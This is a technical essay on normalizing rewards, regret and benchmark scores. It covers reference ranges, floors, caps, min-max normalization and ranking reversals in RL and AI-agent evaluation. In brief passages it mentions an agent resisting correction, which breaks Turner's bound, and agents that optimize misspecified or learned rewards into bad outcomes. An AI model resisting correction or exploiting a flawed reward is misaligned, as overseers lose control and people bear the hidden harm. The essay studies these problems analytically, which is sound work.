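With the L2 norm throughout, STARC predicts regret better than EPIC and DARD. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls the improvement marginal and notes that VAL takes much more computation than EPIC or DARD because it requires estimates of a policy's future rewards. "Marginal" seems too harsh for a rise in correlation from 0.778 to 0.856, but DARD reaches 0.861 with a better choice of norms, so much of the gap can be closed without VAL. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a variant of VAL that is not strictly a STARC distance, because it removes shaping but not differences in how rewards are spread over outcomes. STARC has a clearer advantage when each method is used with its worst combination of norms, where its correlation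 was 0.707 and EPIC's was 0.052.

Every method performed very badly without the division, partly because the experimenters had multiplied most of the random functions by a random factor, which affects a distance unless it is divided out. The test also favours STARC somewhat, because it measures success by regret divided by the range, the quantity that STARC distances were designed to bound.

The distance between two reward functions can be calculated exactly only in small problems. In a simulated robot-arm task, the experimenters had to estimate it from samples. They got 0.90 for two equivalent reward functions, whose true distance is 0, and 1.71 for two opposite ones (the maximum is 2 without halving). The estimates put the two pairs in the right order, but such estimates can't be treated as bounds on regret.

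All of these distances also require the true reward function. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for data that include the true rewards. They are therefore suitable for testing a reward-learning method on a known task before using it on an unknown one.

### When the true reward could be anything

Turner divides by the same range for a different purpose. He asks how well an agent can do if it has only a set of candidate reward functions and no way to learn which is true. He calls regret divided by this range proportional regret. He proves that if the candidates include a function R with a range above zero and a reversed version of it, −mR + b with m positive, then every policy has a proportional regret of at least 1/2 under at least one candidate.

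No policy can guarantee a regret below 1/2. Reversing the reward swaps the best and worst policies, so a regret of r becomes 1 − r, and at least one of these is 1/2 or more. With the original two doors, a robot that goes right on eight trips of ten has a regret of 0.2 if right is the better door and 0.8 if the values are swapped. Tossing a coin gives a regret of exactly 0.5 in either case.

One half is a minimum, and the regret can be higher. If exactly one of ten doors gives a reward and the robot never finds out which, the lowest regret it can guarantee is 0.9, which it achieves by using all ten equally often.

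This theorem doesn't apply when designers can rule out the exact reverse of a plausible goal, as they usually can in practice. The result would be alarming if designers knew nothing about what they wanted. Turner takes the theorem as a reason to make sure that an agent can gather information about people's preferences.

He also considers a supervisor who can replace the agent's policy with the optimal one after t steps. If the agent can always get back to its starting point within k steps, its proportional regret is at most 1 − γ^(t+k). With γ = 0.99, t = 10 and k = 5, this bound is 0.14, whatever the true reward function. But the guarantee assumes an agent that never resists correction, and it fails if the agent has to make an irreversible choice early.

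### What the definition requires

Theorists must know the returns of the best and the worst policy to divide by the range. In small problems, the algorithm that finds the best policy also finds the worst when run on −R1. In large problems, finding the worst policy can be as hard as finding the best, and failing to find it distorts the normalized regret. An evaluator who overlooked the middle of the three doors would mistake always going left for the worst policy. The range would shrink from 20 to 10, and the normalized regret of the robot that optimizes R2 would rise from 0.5 to 1.

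The range must also be above zero. Skalse and Abate call a reward function trivial if every policy has the same expected return under it. Turner defines proportional regret as 0 in this case. The soundness condition avoids the problem by multiplying by the range instead of dividing by it. Even a positive, exactly known range can mislead, because a catastrophic worst policy makes every other loss look negligible.

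## What information does normalization discard?

Normalization discards two numbers per task, the lower reference L and the upper reference U. Anyone who has both can recover the raw score from the normalized score z as L + z(U − L), so normalization loses no information if the benchmark publishes them. Without them, a reader who sees a score of 0.9 can't tell whether the remaining 0.1 is a small or large difference in raw score. Publishing the references does not recover the information evaluators discard when they average over runs and tasks or clip scores at a minimum or maximum. It also doesn't recover anything the reward function was not designed to count.

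### Stakes

Suppose a program orders stock for a shop, and its return is the day's profit in dollars. Of the four policies it can follow, two make money, one sells nothing, and one bankrupts the shop with an enormous mistaken order.

| Policy | Return | Normalized regret, all four policies | Normalized regret, first three only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly worse | 90 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
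| Sells nothing | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Bankrupts the shop | −1,000,000 | 1 | – |

A program that sells nothing costs the shop $100, whether or not the normalization range includes the bankrupting policy. If it does, the $100 is a ten-thousandth of the range, and this useless program gets a nearly perfect score. If it doesn't, the same program gets the worst possible score. The bankrupting policy changes the score this way even if no program ever follows it.

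In a second shop, every policy earns between $99.99 and $100. A program that loses a cent there has a normalized regret of 1. By the argument in *STARC* for dividing by the range, this score is right because the program lost as much as it could.

Averaging normalized regret across the two shops can make the program that lost less money look worse. Program A loses $100 in the first shop and nothing in the second, for a mean normalized regret of 0.00005. Program B loses nothing in the first and a cent in the second, for a mean of 0.5. B's mean is 10,000 times A's, although A lost 10,000 times as much money. Multiplying each normalized regret by its shop's range before adding would fix this, but the evaluator would need to know both ranges.

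Defenders of the division can reply that a reward function that only encodes preferences has no absolute stakes for normalization to discard. *STARC* notes that preferences determine a utility function only up to a positive factor and an added constant, so we can set one option's utility to 0, scale the whole function to a standard size, and still predict every choice. If the shop's owner would make the same choices whether we write her utilities as 100 and 90 or as 100 million and 90 million, the larger numbers do not mean she cares more. Normalized regret also keeps the ratios between losses. In the first shop, it correctly shows that selling nothing is ten times as bad as losing $10 and trivial next to bankruptcy.

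Dollars and injuries, however, mean something outside the task. An owner who could pay $50 a day for a better program needs to know whether it would save her $100 or a cent, and she can't work that out from a normalized regret. A hospital would want to know whether a regret of 0.1 stands for one avoidable injury a year or a thousand. The defence therefore holds for choosing among policies within one task, but not for comparing a loss with anything outside that task. Averaging over tasks makes such a comparison, because it treats the full range of each task as equally important.

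Philosophers face the same problem when they compare utilities between people, or weigh moral theories against each other without knowing which is right. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* treats the two kinds of comparison as formally analogous. It argues against earlier methods and recommends giving every utility function the same variance, because this most plausibly gives each person or theory an equal say. The Alignment Forum post *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* works through several methods, including max-min normalization, which divides by the range, and max-mean normalization, which uses the mean in place of the minimum.

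Neither alternative helps much in the first shop. The $100 loss is 0.0004 under max-mean normalization and 0.0002 standard deviations if we equalize variance, since the standard deviation of the four returns is about $433,000. Equalizing variance does help when few of the policies are disastrous. With 9,999 ordinary policies and one that bankrupts the shop, the standard deviation falls to about $10,000 and the same loss is 0.01 standard deviations, while dividing by the range still gives 0.0001. But this result depends on how we count policies, and there is seldom a natural way to do that.

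Units also matter to anyone who dislikes risk. The criterion in *Stable Policy Learning* (2026) is expected regret plus a constant ρ times a variance. Multiplying all outcomes by *a* multiplies the regret by *a* but the variance by *a*². For the robot with two doors, always going right has no regret and a variance of 40, while always going left has a regret of 10 and no variance. The table uses ρ = 0.1, and a lower total is better.

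| Unit of reward | Always right | Always left | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 0 + 4 = 4 | 10 + 0 = 10 | Right |
| Tenths of points | 0 + 400 = 400 | 100 + 0 = 100 | Left |
| Normalized, range of 10 points | 0 + 0.04 = 0.04 | 1 + 0 = 1 | Right |

To keep the same attitude to risk after normalizing, an evaluator has to multiply ρ by the range, which is the number that normalization discarded. (One could object that a dislike of risk belongs in the utility function, as it does in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Few benchmark scores are utilities in that sense.)

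### Spread and tails

Two agents with the same average can differ greatly in how often they fail. Suppose one robot collects 18 points every day. A second collects 20 points on nine days out of ten, but gets stuck and collects nothing on the tenth. Both average 18 points. As before, tossing a coin (15 points) counts as 0 and the optimum (20 points) as 1, so both robots score 0.6.

| | Steady robot | Erratic robot |
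|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 18 | 18 |
| Mean normalized score | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Median normalized score | 0.6 | 1 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.6 | 1 |
| Days worse than tossing a coin | 0% | 10% |

When each day is normalized separately, the erratic robot's scores are nine 1s and one −3, so the division leaves its failure visible. Averaging the scores hides the failure. The median and the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of the scores, hide it more than the mean does, because both give the robot a perfect score of 1.

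Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended the interquartile mean because a few extreme runs barely affect it and because it needs fewer runs than the median to detect an improvement. Its insensitivity to extreme runs is useful if those runs are flukes, but a drawback if they are the failures a user most needs to know about. Agarwal and colleagues also recommended plotting the share of runs that scored above each score τ, which avoids this problem by showing the whole distribution. The steady robot scores above 0 every day but never above 0.9, while the erratic robot scores above 0.9 on 90% of days and 0 or below on the rest.

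Most research groups train an agent three to ten times per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained several agents 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, with only two to three hours of play per run. They plotted the human-normalized scores of one of these agents, DER, for each game, and in most games the scores did not follow a bell curve. The distribution was lopsided in Kung Fu Master and had a long tail in Bank Heist and Frostbite. In Hero the scores formed separate clusters, so the average could easily be a score that few runs produced. In Boxing, some runs of the same training procedure produced agents that played better than random, and others produced agents that played worse.

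Even these plots don't show how an agent's score varies from game to game. Each run's score is an average over 100 games played after training, computed before any normalization. If an agent plays well but fails disastrously in one game out of 100, that failure is nearly invisible in the average.

Averaging over tasks or groups of people has a similar effect, and an extra penalty for large regrets changes the ranking only if it is applied before averaging. Suppose one agent has normalized regrets of 0 and 0.4 on two tasks, and another has 0.2 on both. The mean is 0.2 for each. An evaluator who considers large regrets especially bad might square them. Squaring before averaging gives 0.08 for the first agent and 0.04 for the second, so the second is better. Squaring after averaging gives 0.04 for both. *Leave No One Undermined* (2025), which studies how a planner should assign treatments to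 different groups, makes the general point that a planner who averages first ranks the options exactly like someone who doesn't care about unequal regret.

That study also warns against pooling groups before calculating regret. Suppose a treatment gives each member of one group 3 points and takes 1 point from each member of an equally large group. On the pooled average, treating everyone gains 1 point per person and has no regret. Calculated separately, the regret is 0 for the first group and 1 for the second, whose members would have been better off without treatment.

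Noise can make a normalized score less informative too. *BoLT* (2026), a benchmark for methods that search for good settings in expensive language-model tasks, compares two measures. Simple regret uses the true quality of what a method found. Normalized regret uses only observed values:

(y_best − y_min) / (y_max − y_min)

Here y_min and y_max are the lowest and highest of the best observed values across all methods and iterations. Despite the name, higher is better. Each observation contains random error, so the best observed value tends to be better than the setting's true value. If two methods find settings with true values of 0.80 and 0.81, and errors of 0.03 are common, the weaker method will often score higher.

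The benchmark's designers split ten repetitions into two halves and ranked the methods in each half. The two rankings agreed far more often under simple regret than under normalized regret. The lower agreement under normalized regret comes from noise and from picking the best of many noisy values, not from dividing by a common range. The designers therefore use simple regret wherever they know the true values, and normalized regret only for real runs, where the true values are unknown.

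### Floors and caps

A floor replaces every score below some value with that value. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, used one to compare six AI research agents. Each agent had 100 steps to improve a working machine-learning program, and repeated this three times on each of 18 tasks. All six used the same language model, GPT-5.4, so differences should come from how they search for improvements. For tasks where higher is better, the score is

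max(0, (agent − baseline) / |best possible − worst possible|)

where the baseline is the result of the unmodified program. In one task, the baseline recognizes images with an accuracy of 0.756. An agent that changes nothing scores 0. So does an agent that reduces the accuracy to 0.1. For someone who plans to let an agent modify a program unsupervised, this may be the most important difference between the two.

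Scores of zero are common enough to matter. On a task about training under a strict privacy limit, three of the six agents never beat the baseline, and their published scores don't show whether they made the program worse or left it as good as it was.

A floor can also make an agent look useful when its average effect is harmful. On a task about predicting the effects of treatments, The AI Scientist v2, an agent that explores a tree of possible changes, has a mean score of 0.040 and a standard deviation of 0.068 over three attempts. One score of 0.12 and two zeros would produce almost exactly these figures. If those were the scores, the agent reduced the prediction error by 12% once and failed twice. If the two failures had each increased the error by 10%, the published mean would still be 0.040, but the mean without the floor would be about −0.03, which is worse than leaving the program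 unchanged.

With the floor, an agent can even get a positive average score by chance alone. Suppose an agent's changes raise or lower test accuracy by 0.03 with equal probability. Its true average improvement is 0, but because drops are scored as 0, its average score is 0.015.

The damage hidden in this benchmark is probably small in most cases, because Zou and colleagues test only the version of the program that did best on separate validation data, which should filter out most severe failures. They also report a win rate, which is how often each agent's raw result beats another's, with no floor applied. In a comparison that included a seventh agent, The AI Scientist v1 and an agent called AIRA both had a mean score of 0.132, but The AI Scientist v1 won 40.4% of its comparisons and AIRA won 28.4%. However, the win rate ignores the size of each win, so an agent that slightly damages a program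 and one that ruins it lose equally to an agent that leaves it alone.

Capping scores at 1 discards differences above that level, so DQN's normalized score of 13.3 in Breakout counts as 1. Agarwal and colleagues recommended the optimality gap, which is 1 minus the mean capped score. They justified it for cases where improvements beyond the target matter little, such as when the aim is to reach human level.

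A cap can make poor scores easier to see by ignoring very high ones. In results for 55 Atari games, Agarwal and colleagues found that agents ranked differently by optimality gap, which caps scores, than by median or interquartile mean. Newer agents had improved on average relative to humans, but seemed to do worse on games where agents were still below human level. DreamerV2 and M-IQN scored above 50 times the human reference range in the game James Bond, which raised their uncapped means considerably.

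### Difficulty

A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 adds as much to an average as a rise from 0.9 to 1, but one may be much harder to achieve. In Zou and colleagues' results, Autoresearch, an agent that keeps a change only if it improves the validation result, raised accuracy by 0.054 on the privacy task and by 0.048 on a task with very few labelled images. The two gains count almost equally in its mean. But the privacy result was exceptional, since the next best agent gained only 0.006. Its result on the other task was good but not the best, as all six agents gained at least 0.019 and one gained 0.067.

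Easy gains can also dominate an average. Zou and colleagues split their tasks into nine where an agent's changes to the program quickly bring improvements and nine where improvements are sparse. Autoresearch averaged 0.349 on the first group and 0.035 on the second, where it ranked sixth of seven agents. The AI Scientist v2 averaged 0.067 on the second group, nearly twice Autoresearch's score. Yet their overall means were 0.192 and 0.193, because the second group contributes so little to either. The split is only suggestive evidence about difficulty, since Zou and colleagues based it on the same agents' results rather than on prior knowledge of the tasks.

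Equal steps on a normalized scale may also differ in how much they matter. One FML-bench task is to make a language model forget facts about fictional authors. A statistical test compares the modified model with one that never learned those facts and gives a p-value, which is close to 0 when the two are easy to tell apart. The original program's p-value is around 10⁻¹⁶⁷, so Zou and colleagues score the exponent:

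| Normalized score | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻¹⁶⁷ |
| 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁵⁰ |
| 0.2 | 10⁻¹³³ |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 1 | 1 |

Raising the score from 0.1 to 0.2 has no practical value, because the test distinguishes the two models with near certainty at both scores, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 turns failure into success. The best agent's average of 0.968 is close to 1, yet it corresponds to a p-value of about 1 in 200,000. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the test would stop detecting a difference only at a score of about 0.992.

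As with RE-Bench's logarithms, the spacing comes from the choice of raw score, not from the division. Scoring the p-value itself would have been no better, because agents' scores would have stayed near 0 until the very end, hiding their progress.

A linear scale is the better guide for someone who wants to use an agent, provided the return measures what people want. A given gain is then worth the same however much work it took, and an even chance of 0.1 or 0.3 is worth as much as a certain 0.2. Stretching the scale to reward difficult gains would break this equivalence. However, a linear score can badly mislead someone who wants to know how fast research is progressing.

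Evaluators can report difficulty separately, as RE-Bench does by giving the share of expert attempts that matched the reference solution. ARC-AGI-3 instead makes its score nonlinear by squaring a measure of efficiency.

### Effects outside the return

Some information is missing before anyone computes a return. Suppose that two robots both go through the right door on every trip and earn 20 points on average, but one of them knocks over a neighbour's plants on the way. The reward doesn't depend on the plants, so both robots have a normalized score of 1. No choice of references can separate them, because their returns are identical. An evaluator could recover the stakes in the two shops by looking up the ranges, but would have to watch the robots to find out about the plants.

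Optimization can make such omissions more serious. According to *STARC*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that, under certain assumptions, optimizing a reward function that includes only some of the features people care about can have arbitrarily bad results. An agent that optimizes such a reward function well would have a normalized score close to 1 even when the results are bad.

A high normalized return under a learned reward function is weak evidence of a high return under the true one. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that a learned function with a sufficiently small expected error on test data guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error, there are realistic sets of data for which the learned function is that accurate and the resulting policy still has large regret. This happens mainly because an agent in training moves towards behaviour that the data hardly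 covered. Similar problems remain when designers penalize the agent for straying too far from its original behaviour, as is common when training language models on human feedback.

Designers can try to put the missing effects into the reward. Turner analyses a penalty for side effects that does not require a list of everything that might go wrong. Designers choose a set of other goals and calculate how much an action, compared with doing nothing, changes the best return the agent could still achieve on each goal. The penalty is proportional to the average size of these changes, whether up or down. Turner proves that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, this average is less than 1 for a move the agent can undo in one step. With a discount factor of 0.99, changes that permanently close off options can approach 100.

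The penalty could catch some damage, such as breaking something the other goals require. It would miss damage to the plants if none of those goals involved them. It also penalizes some harmless or useful changes, because an action that increases what the agent could achieve counts as a side effect. An evaluator who adopts the penalty has to recompute the references under the new reward, since the best policy may no longer be the one that earned 20 points.

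## How can changing a reference or adding a competitor reverse a ranking?

A mean of normalized scores weights each task by 1 divided by its reference range, so changing a reference can change how much the task counts. If each of two agents beats the other on some task, changing the weights can put either one first. Adding a competitor can also reverse their order when evaluators take the references from the agents being compared, even if the new agent loses to both of them on every task.

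### Reference ranges are hidden weights

Suppose agents A and B have returns Aᵢ and Bᵢ on task i, which has lower reference Lᵢ and reference range rᵢ. The gap between their normalized scores on that task is

(Aᵢ − Lᵢ)/rᵢ − (Bᵢ − Lᵢ)/rᵢ = (Aᵢ − Bᵢ)/rᵢ

Averaged over n tasks, this becomes

mean score of A − mean score of B = (1/n) × the sum over all tasks of (Aᵢ − Bᵢ)/rᵢ

Ranking agents by mean normalized score is therefore the same as ranking them by the sum of their raw scores, with each task's score multiplied by 1/rᵢ. The lower reference affects the ranking only through the range rᵢ. If an evaluator raises both references of a task by 50 points, every normalized score on that task changes, but the gaps between agents stay the same.

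Suppose two tasks each have a lower reference of 0. Agent A earns 60 points on the first task and 100 on the second, while agent B earns 30 on the first and 300 on the second.

| Upper references | Mean score of A | Mean score of B | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 1,000 | (0.60 + 0.10)/2 = 0.35 | (0.30 + 0.30)/2 = 0.30 | A |
| 100 and 400 | (0.60 + 0.25)/2 = 0.425 | (0.30 + 0.75)/2 = 0.525 | B |

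The ranges set an exchange rate between the tasks. With the first pair of references, one point on the first task is worth ten on the second, and with the other pair it is worth four. A leads by 30 points on the first task and B by 200 on the second, so the agents tie at an exchange rate of 200/30, or about 6.7. Both pairs could be chosen in good faith, since 1,000 might be a champion's score and 400 a typical player's. But an evaluator who uses a stronger player as the reference for one task also makes that task count for less, probably without intending to.

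The same trick works on any two agents that each win at least one task. If we shrink the range of a task that A wins and leave the other ranges alone, that task's term in the sum grows without limit and eventually outweighs all the others. Shrinking the range of a task that B wins puts B first. A is safe only if it is at least as good as B on every task and better on at least one. No term is then negative, so A stays ahead whatever the ranges are. (Capping scores at 1 can still produce a tie, if A's only leads are above the cap.)

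Real ranges are partly constrained, so we can calculate how large an error in them would reverse the ranking. Let G be the sum of A's normalized leads on the tasks it wins, and H the sum of B's leads on the others. If each range could be up to k times too small or too large, then in the worst case for A, G shrinks by a factor of k and H grows by a factor of k. A is therefore sure to stay first only if G/H is greater than k². With upper references of 100 and 1,000, G is 0.3 and H is 0.2, so k can be at most about 1.22, and human reference scores can easily be off by more than that.

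Averaging can still be legitimate. Adding up results from different tasks requires some exchange rate between them, and using raw points also sets one. But evaluators usually choose references for other reasons, such as which player was available, and the exchange rate is a by-product of that choice.

Even changes that seem unrelated to scoring can alter each test's weight in an average. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, replaced some of the correct answers in language-model tests with random ones. Suppose two models get 90% and 70% of a set of two-choice questions right. If coin tosses replace half of the answer key, their expected accuracies fall to 70% and 60%. The models keep their order on that test, but the gap between them halves, and so does the test's weight in an average of raw accuracies. Zhang and Hardt found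 that such noise substantially reordered the OpenLLM leaderboard. Normalizing would cancel the effect if the evaluator remeasured both references with the noisy answer key.

They also found that benchmarks were more sensitive to irrelevant changes the more their tasks differed in how they ranked the models. The formula for the gap explains this, because no weights can reorder the models if every task ranks them in the same order. Benchmarks usually include many tasks for variety, but if varied tasks rank the models differently, changing the weights can change the overall ranking.

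### Ratios and the geometric mean

The same problem arises when people compare computers. They often time a set of programs on each machine and divide each time by a reference machine's time for the same program. In 1986, Philip Fleming and John Wallace showed that the arithmetic mean of these ratios can rank the machines differently depending on the reference. They recommended the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n numbers.

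Suppose computer X runs two programs in 10 and 50 seconds, and computer Y takes 20 seconds for each. Lower ratios are better.

| | Arithmetic mean, X as reference | Arithmetic mean, Y as reference | Geometric mean, X as reference | Geometric mean, Y as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.12 |
| Y | 1.2 | 1 | 0.89 | 1 |

By the arithmetic mean, each computer is faster when it is its own reference. By the geometric mean, Y is faster in both cases and by the same factor. The arithmetic mean of ratios is a special case of the mean normalized score, with a lower reference of 0 and the reference machine's time as the range, so the reference machine sets the weights. In a geometric mean, the reference times multiply together into a single factor that is the same for every machine. It cancels when we compare two of them:

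geometric mean of A / geometric mean of B = nth root of (A₁/B₁ × A₂/B₂ × … × Aₙ/Bₙ)

In the first example, agent A's geometric mean is 0.82 times agent B's with either pair of upper references, so B ranks first in both cases.

Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, apply Fleming and Wallace's result to agents. They warn that putting a different algorithm in the denominator can change the order of the others. They agree that a geometric mean would fix this, but point out that ratios have other flaws it would not fix. For example, a task with scores between 0 and 1 will produce much larger ratios than one with scores between 1,000 and 1,001.

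Normalized scores are also often zero or negative, which makes the geometric mean unsuitable. A single zero makes the whole product zero, so DQN's failure in Montezuma's Revenge would give it a mean of zero regardless of its results in other games. If one of two scores is negative, their product is negative and has no real square root. Two negative scores are worse because their product is positive, so an agent with −0.5 on both tasks would get a geometric mean of 0.5.

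The geometric mean protects a ranking from changes to the range, which cancels, but not from changes to the lower reference, which the formula subtracts before multiplying. Suppose that random play on the first task earns 20 points instead of 0. A's lead over random play is now 40 points and B's is 10, so A's geometric mean rises from 0.82 to 1.15 times B's, putting A ahead. With the arithmetic mean, the lower reference cancels but the range doesn't.

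A common way to handle zeros in a geometric mean is to add a constant to every number first. *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*, Mittelmann's long-running comparison of programs that solve optimization problems, uses this shifted geometric mean. Adding a few seconds to running times makes sense because it keeps tiny differences on easy problems from mattering much. Any particular constant is harder to justify for normalized scores. If agent A scores 0 and 1 on two tasks and agent B scores 0.1 on both, B ranks higher when the constant is 0.01, but A ranks higher when it is 0.1.

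Even when all scores are positive, doubling one from 0.01 to 0.02 makes up for halving another from 1 to 0.5 in the geometric mean. That may suit someone who cares about proportional improvement, but the geometric mean is a poor guide to total running time. A computer that runs two programs in 1 and 100 seconds has a lower, and therefore better, geometric mean than one that runs them in 3 and 40 seconds, although it takes more than twice as long in total.

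### Competitors as references

With the inter-algorithm scheme, also called min-max normalization, the worst agent on each task gets 0 and the best gets 1. The weights then depend on who takes part. Consider three agents and a weak newcomer, D:

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean score without D | Mean score with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| B | 6 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
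| D | 5 | −90 | – | 0.25 |

Adding D moves A from second place to first, even though D is worse than both A and B on both tasks. D's score of −90 on task 2 widens the range there from 10 points to 100, which cuts B's normalized lead over A from 0.6 to 0.06. A's lead on task 1 stays at 0.4. C's average normalized score rises from 0 to 0.45, although it earned nothing on either task.

A strong new agent can have the same effect. If a specialist with 0 points on task 1 and 100 on task 2 joins instead of D, the range on task 2 again grows to 100 points. A's mean is then 0.52 and B's is 0.35.

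The first Atari scores include a real example of this. The five learning methods included BASS and Basic, a simpler version of BASS. In Battle Zone, DISCO scored 0 while the other four methods scored between 12,751 and 15,820.

| Method | Battle Zone | Freeway | Mean with DISCO | Mean without DISCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 15,534 | 11.3 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| BASS | 12,751 | 16.4 | 0.73 | 0.33 |

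With DISCO in the comparison, BASS's poor result in Battle Zone scores almost as high as Basic's. Without DISCO, BASS is the worst of the four and gets 0. These two games were chosen from 55 because they show the effect, so they aren't evidence about the overall ranking. But they show that one method's failure in one game is enough to reverse the order of two others.

Jordan and colleagues warn that anyone could introduce a terrible algorithm, such as one that always chooses the same action, and push all other scores on a task close to 1. They want an evaluation to withstand this. An evaluator who wanted A to win would only need to find a competitor like D, and could defend including it by saying it made the comparison more complete.

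Min-max normalization is still in use. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report on a model that makes predictions from tables, applies it separately to every split of every dataset. The report counts the tuned and default versions of a model as two models, so a weak default version can set the zero point for all the others. *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on data-science competitions, normalizes within each combination of competition and budget. If a larger budget improved an agent's raw score but improved its competitors' scores more, the agent's normalized score could fall.

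A useful normalized score that stays the same when every raw score shifts by the same amount must depend on either competitors or outside references. *Cross-View Correspondence Is a Measurement Intervention* (Zhang, Hafez and Alanwar, 2026) proves that if such a score depends only on an agent's own raw score, it must be constant. This is because a shift can turn any raw score into any other without changing the result, so every raw score must give the same result.

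### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Voting theory calls the property that D destroys independence of irrelevant alternatives. A voting rule has this property if the order of two candidates depends only on how voters compare those two, not on who else is running. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates can satisfy this condition along with a few others that seem just as reasonable.

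Zhang and Hardt carry the theorem over to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. A benchmark that uses only each task's ranking of the models cannot meet all of these conditions:

- No single task determines the overall order.
- A model that is ahead on every task is ahead overall.
- Other models do not affect the order of two models.
- The method works for every possible combination of rankings.

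The theorem does not cover benchmarks that use the size of the scores. A mean normalized score with fixed references satisfies independence, because the gap between A and B depends only on their returns and the ranges, but someone has to choose those ranges. Min-max normalization also uses the size of the scores, but it violates independence because the competitors' returns set the ranges.

Adding a competitor can still reverse a ranking when agents are compared by rank instead of score. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks using the win rate, which is how often a model beats another model on a task. The language-model benchmark HELM ranks models by win rate.

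| Tasks | Order of three models | Order with a fourth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | M1, M2, M3 | M1, M2, M4, M3 |
| 5 to 7 | M2, M3, M1 | M2, M4, M3, M1 |
| 8 and 9 | M3, M1, M2 | M3, M1, M2, M4 |

At first, M1 and M2 each win 10 of their 18 comparisons. The fourth model loses to M2 on all nine tasks but beats M1 on three, so M2 gains nine wins and M1 only six. M2 now leads by 19 wins to 16, although the order of the original three is unchanged on every task. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 wins for M1, but the orders they list give 16.)

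In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in HELM's results for a world history exam. They took the 15 most accurate models with complete data and averaged each model's ranks for accuracy, speed and output length. Claude-3-Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Then they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude-3-Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Claude-3-Opus lost one place for speed, while GPT-3.5 lost none, and this dropped Claude-3-Opus to fifth overall, behind GPT-3.5. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 of 57 exam subjects.

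Another approach is to compare models two at a time and put A above B if more metrics favour A. Other models can't affect that comparison, but the results can form a cycle. On a logic exam, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. Gordienko and colleagues prove that cycles can't occur if the metrics' rankings meet certain conditions. One such condition is that the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric's ranking peaks at one model and falls in either direction from there. This held for every subject in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they examined, so it is worth checking but can't be assumed.

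Some evaluators want competitors to affect the weights. Vinge, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *NeuCo-Bench*, ran a competition to compress satellite images and gave more weight to tasks on which the entrants' results were more spread out. (Min-max normalization does the opposite, because it divides by the spread.) They reasoned that a task on which everyone does equally well is little help in judging who is better. Their weighting reduced the influence of tasks whose labels were essentially random, but it also let a third team's entry swap first and second place. They recommend a fixed measure for long-term leaderboards, where an update to one method should not rerank the rest.

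Their reasoning has some merit. D's score of −90 may be the first sign that very bad results are possible on task 2, and someone who learns this could reasonably decide that a difference of 6 points is small. That would justify revising the range once, after thinking about what −90 means, but not automatically whenever somebody submits a bad agent, because a user choosing between A and B still gets the same results from each.

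### Performance profiles

The best competitor can also serve as a reference without any averaging. Elizabeth Dolan and Jorge Moré introduced performance profiles in 2002 to compare optimization programs (solvers). For each problem, they divide a solver's time by the fastest solver's time. The profile shows, for every factor f, the share of problems on which the solver took at most f times as long as the fastest. Each problem counts equally toward this share, so a few extreme problems cannot dominate it.

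Gould and Scott (2016), in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, show that removing the fastest solver can reverse the order of the others. Their example has five problems, and lower numbers are better:

| Solver | Results on the five problems | Within a factor of 2 of the best | The same, without solver A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 100% | – |
| B | 1.5, 1.2, 4, 5, 5 | 40% | 100% |
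| C | 1, 2, 2, 20, 20 | 60% | 60% |

With A included, C looks better than B at this factor. But B is much faster than C on the last two problems, where C takes 20 and B takes 5. The profile doesn't show this because both take more than twice as long as A there. Once A is removed, B never takes more than twice as long as the best remaining solver.

Gould and Scott saw a ranking reverse in their own test of solvers on 207 problems. The solver ma97 was fastest on 59% of them and diag on 34%. A third solver, mi35, was fastest least often, and its profile was below the other two for all factors from 1 to 5, so it seemed the worst. When they removed ma97 and redrew the profiles, mi35 was better than diag for all factors from 1 to 10.

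A performance profile correctly shows how close each solver comes to the best one available, which is what someone who can use all of them wants to know. But it can't be trusted to rank the runners-up, and a user who has no licence for the winner needs that ranking. Gould and Scott don't reject profiles, but suggest repeatedly removing the leader and redrawing them until only two solvers are left, whereas Mittelmann avoids performance profiles altogether.

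Agarwal and colleagues recommend comparing agents with plots that show the share of runs above each normalized score. These plots are also called performance profiles, but they don't have this weakness if the references are fixed, such as a random agent and a human, because removing an agent then doesn't change the other agents' curves.

### A reference that moves during training

In XLand, a huge collection of simulated 3D games that DeepMind presented in 2021, an agent's normalized score is its return divided by an upper reference for that game. The designers couldn't calculate the best possible score to use as the reference, so they estimated it as the highest return that some mix of known agents can guarantee against the other known agents. As training produces better agents, the designers add them to the pool and estimate the reference again.

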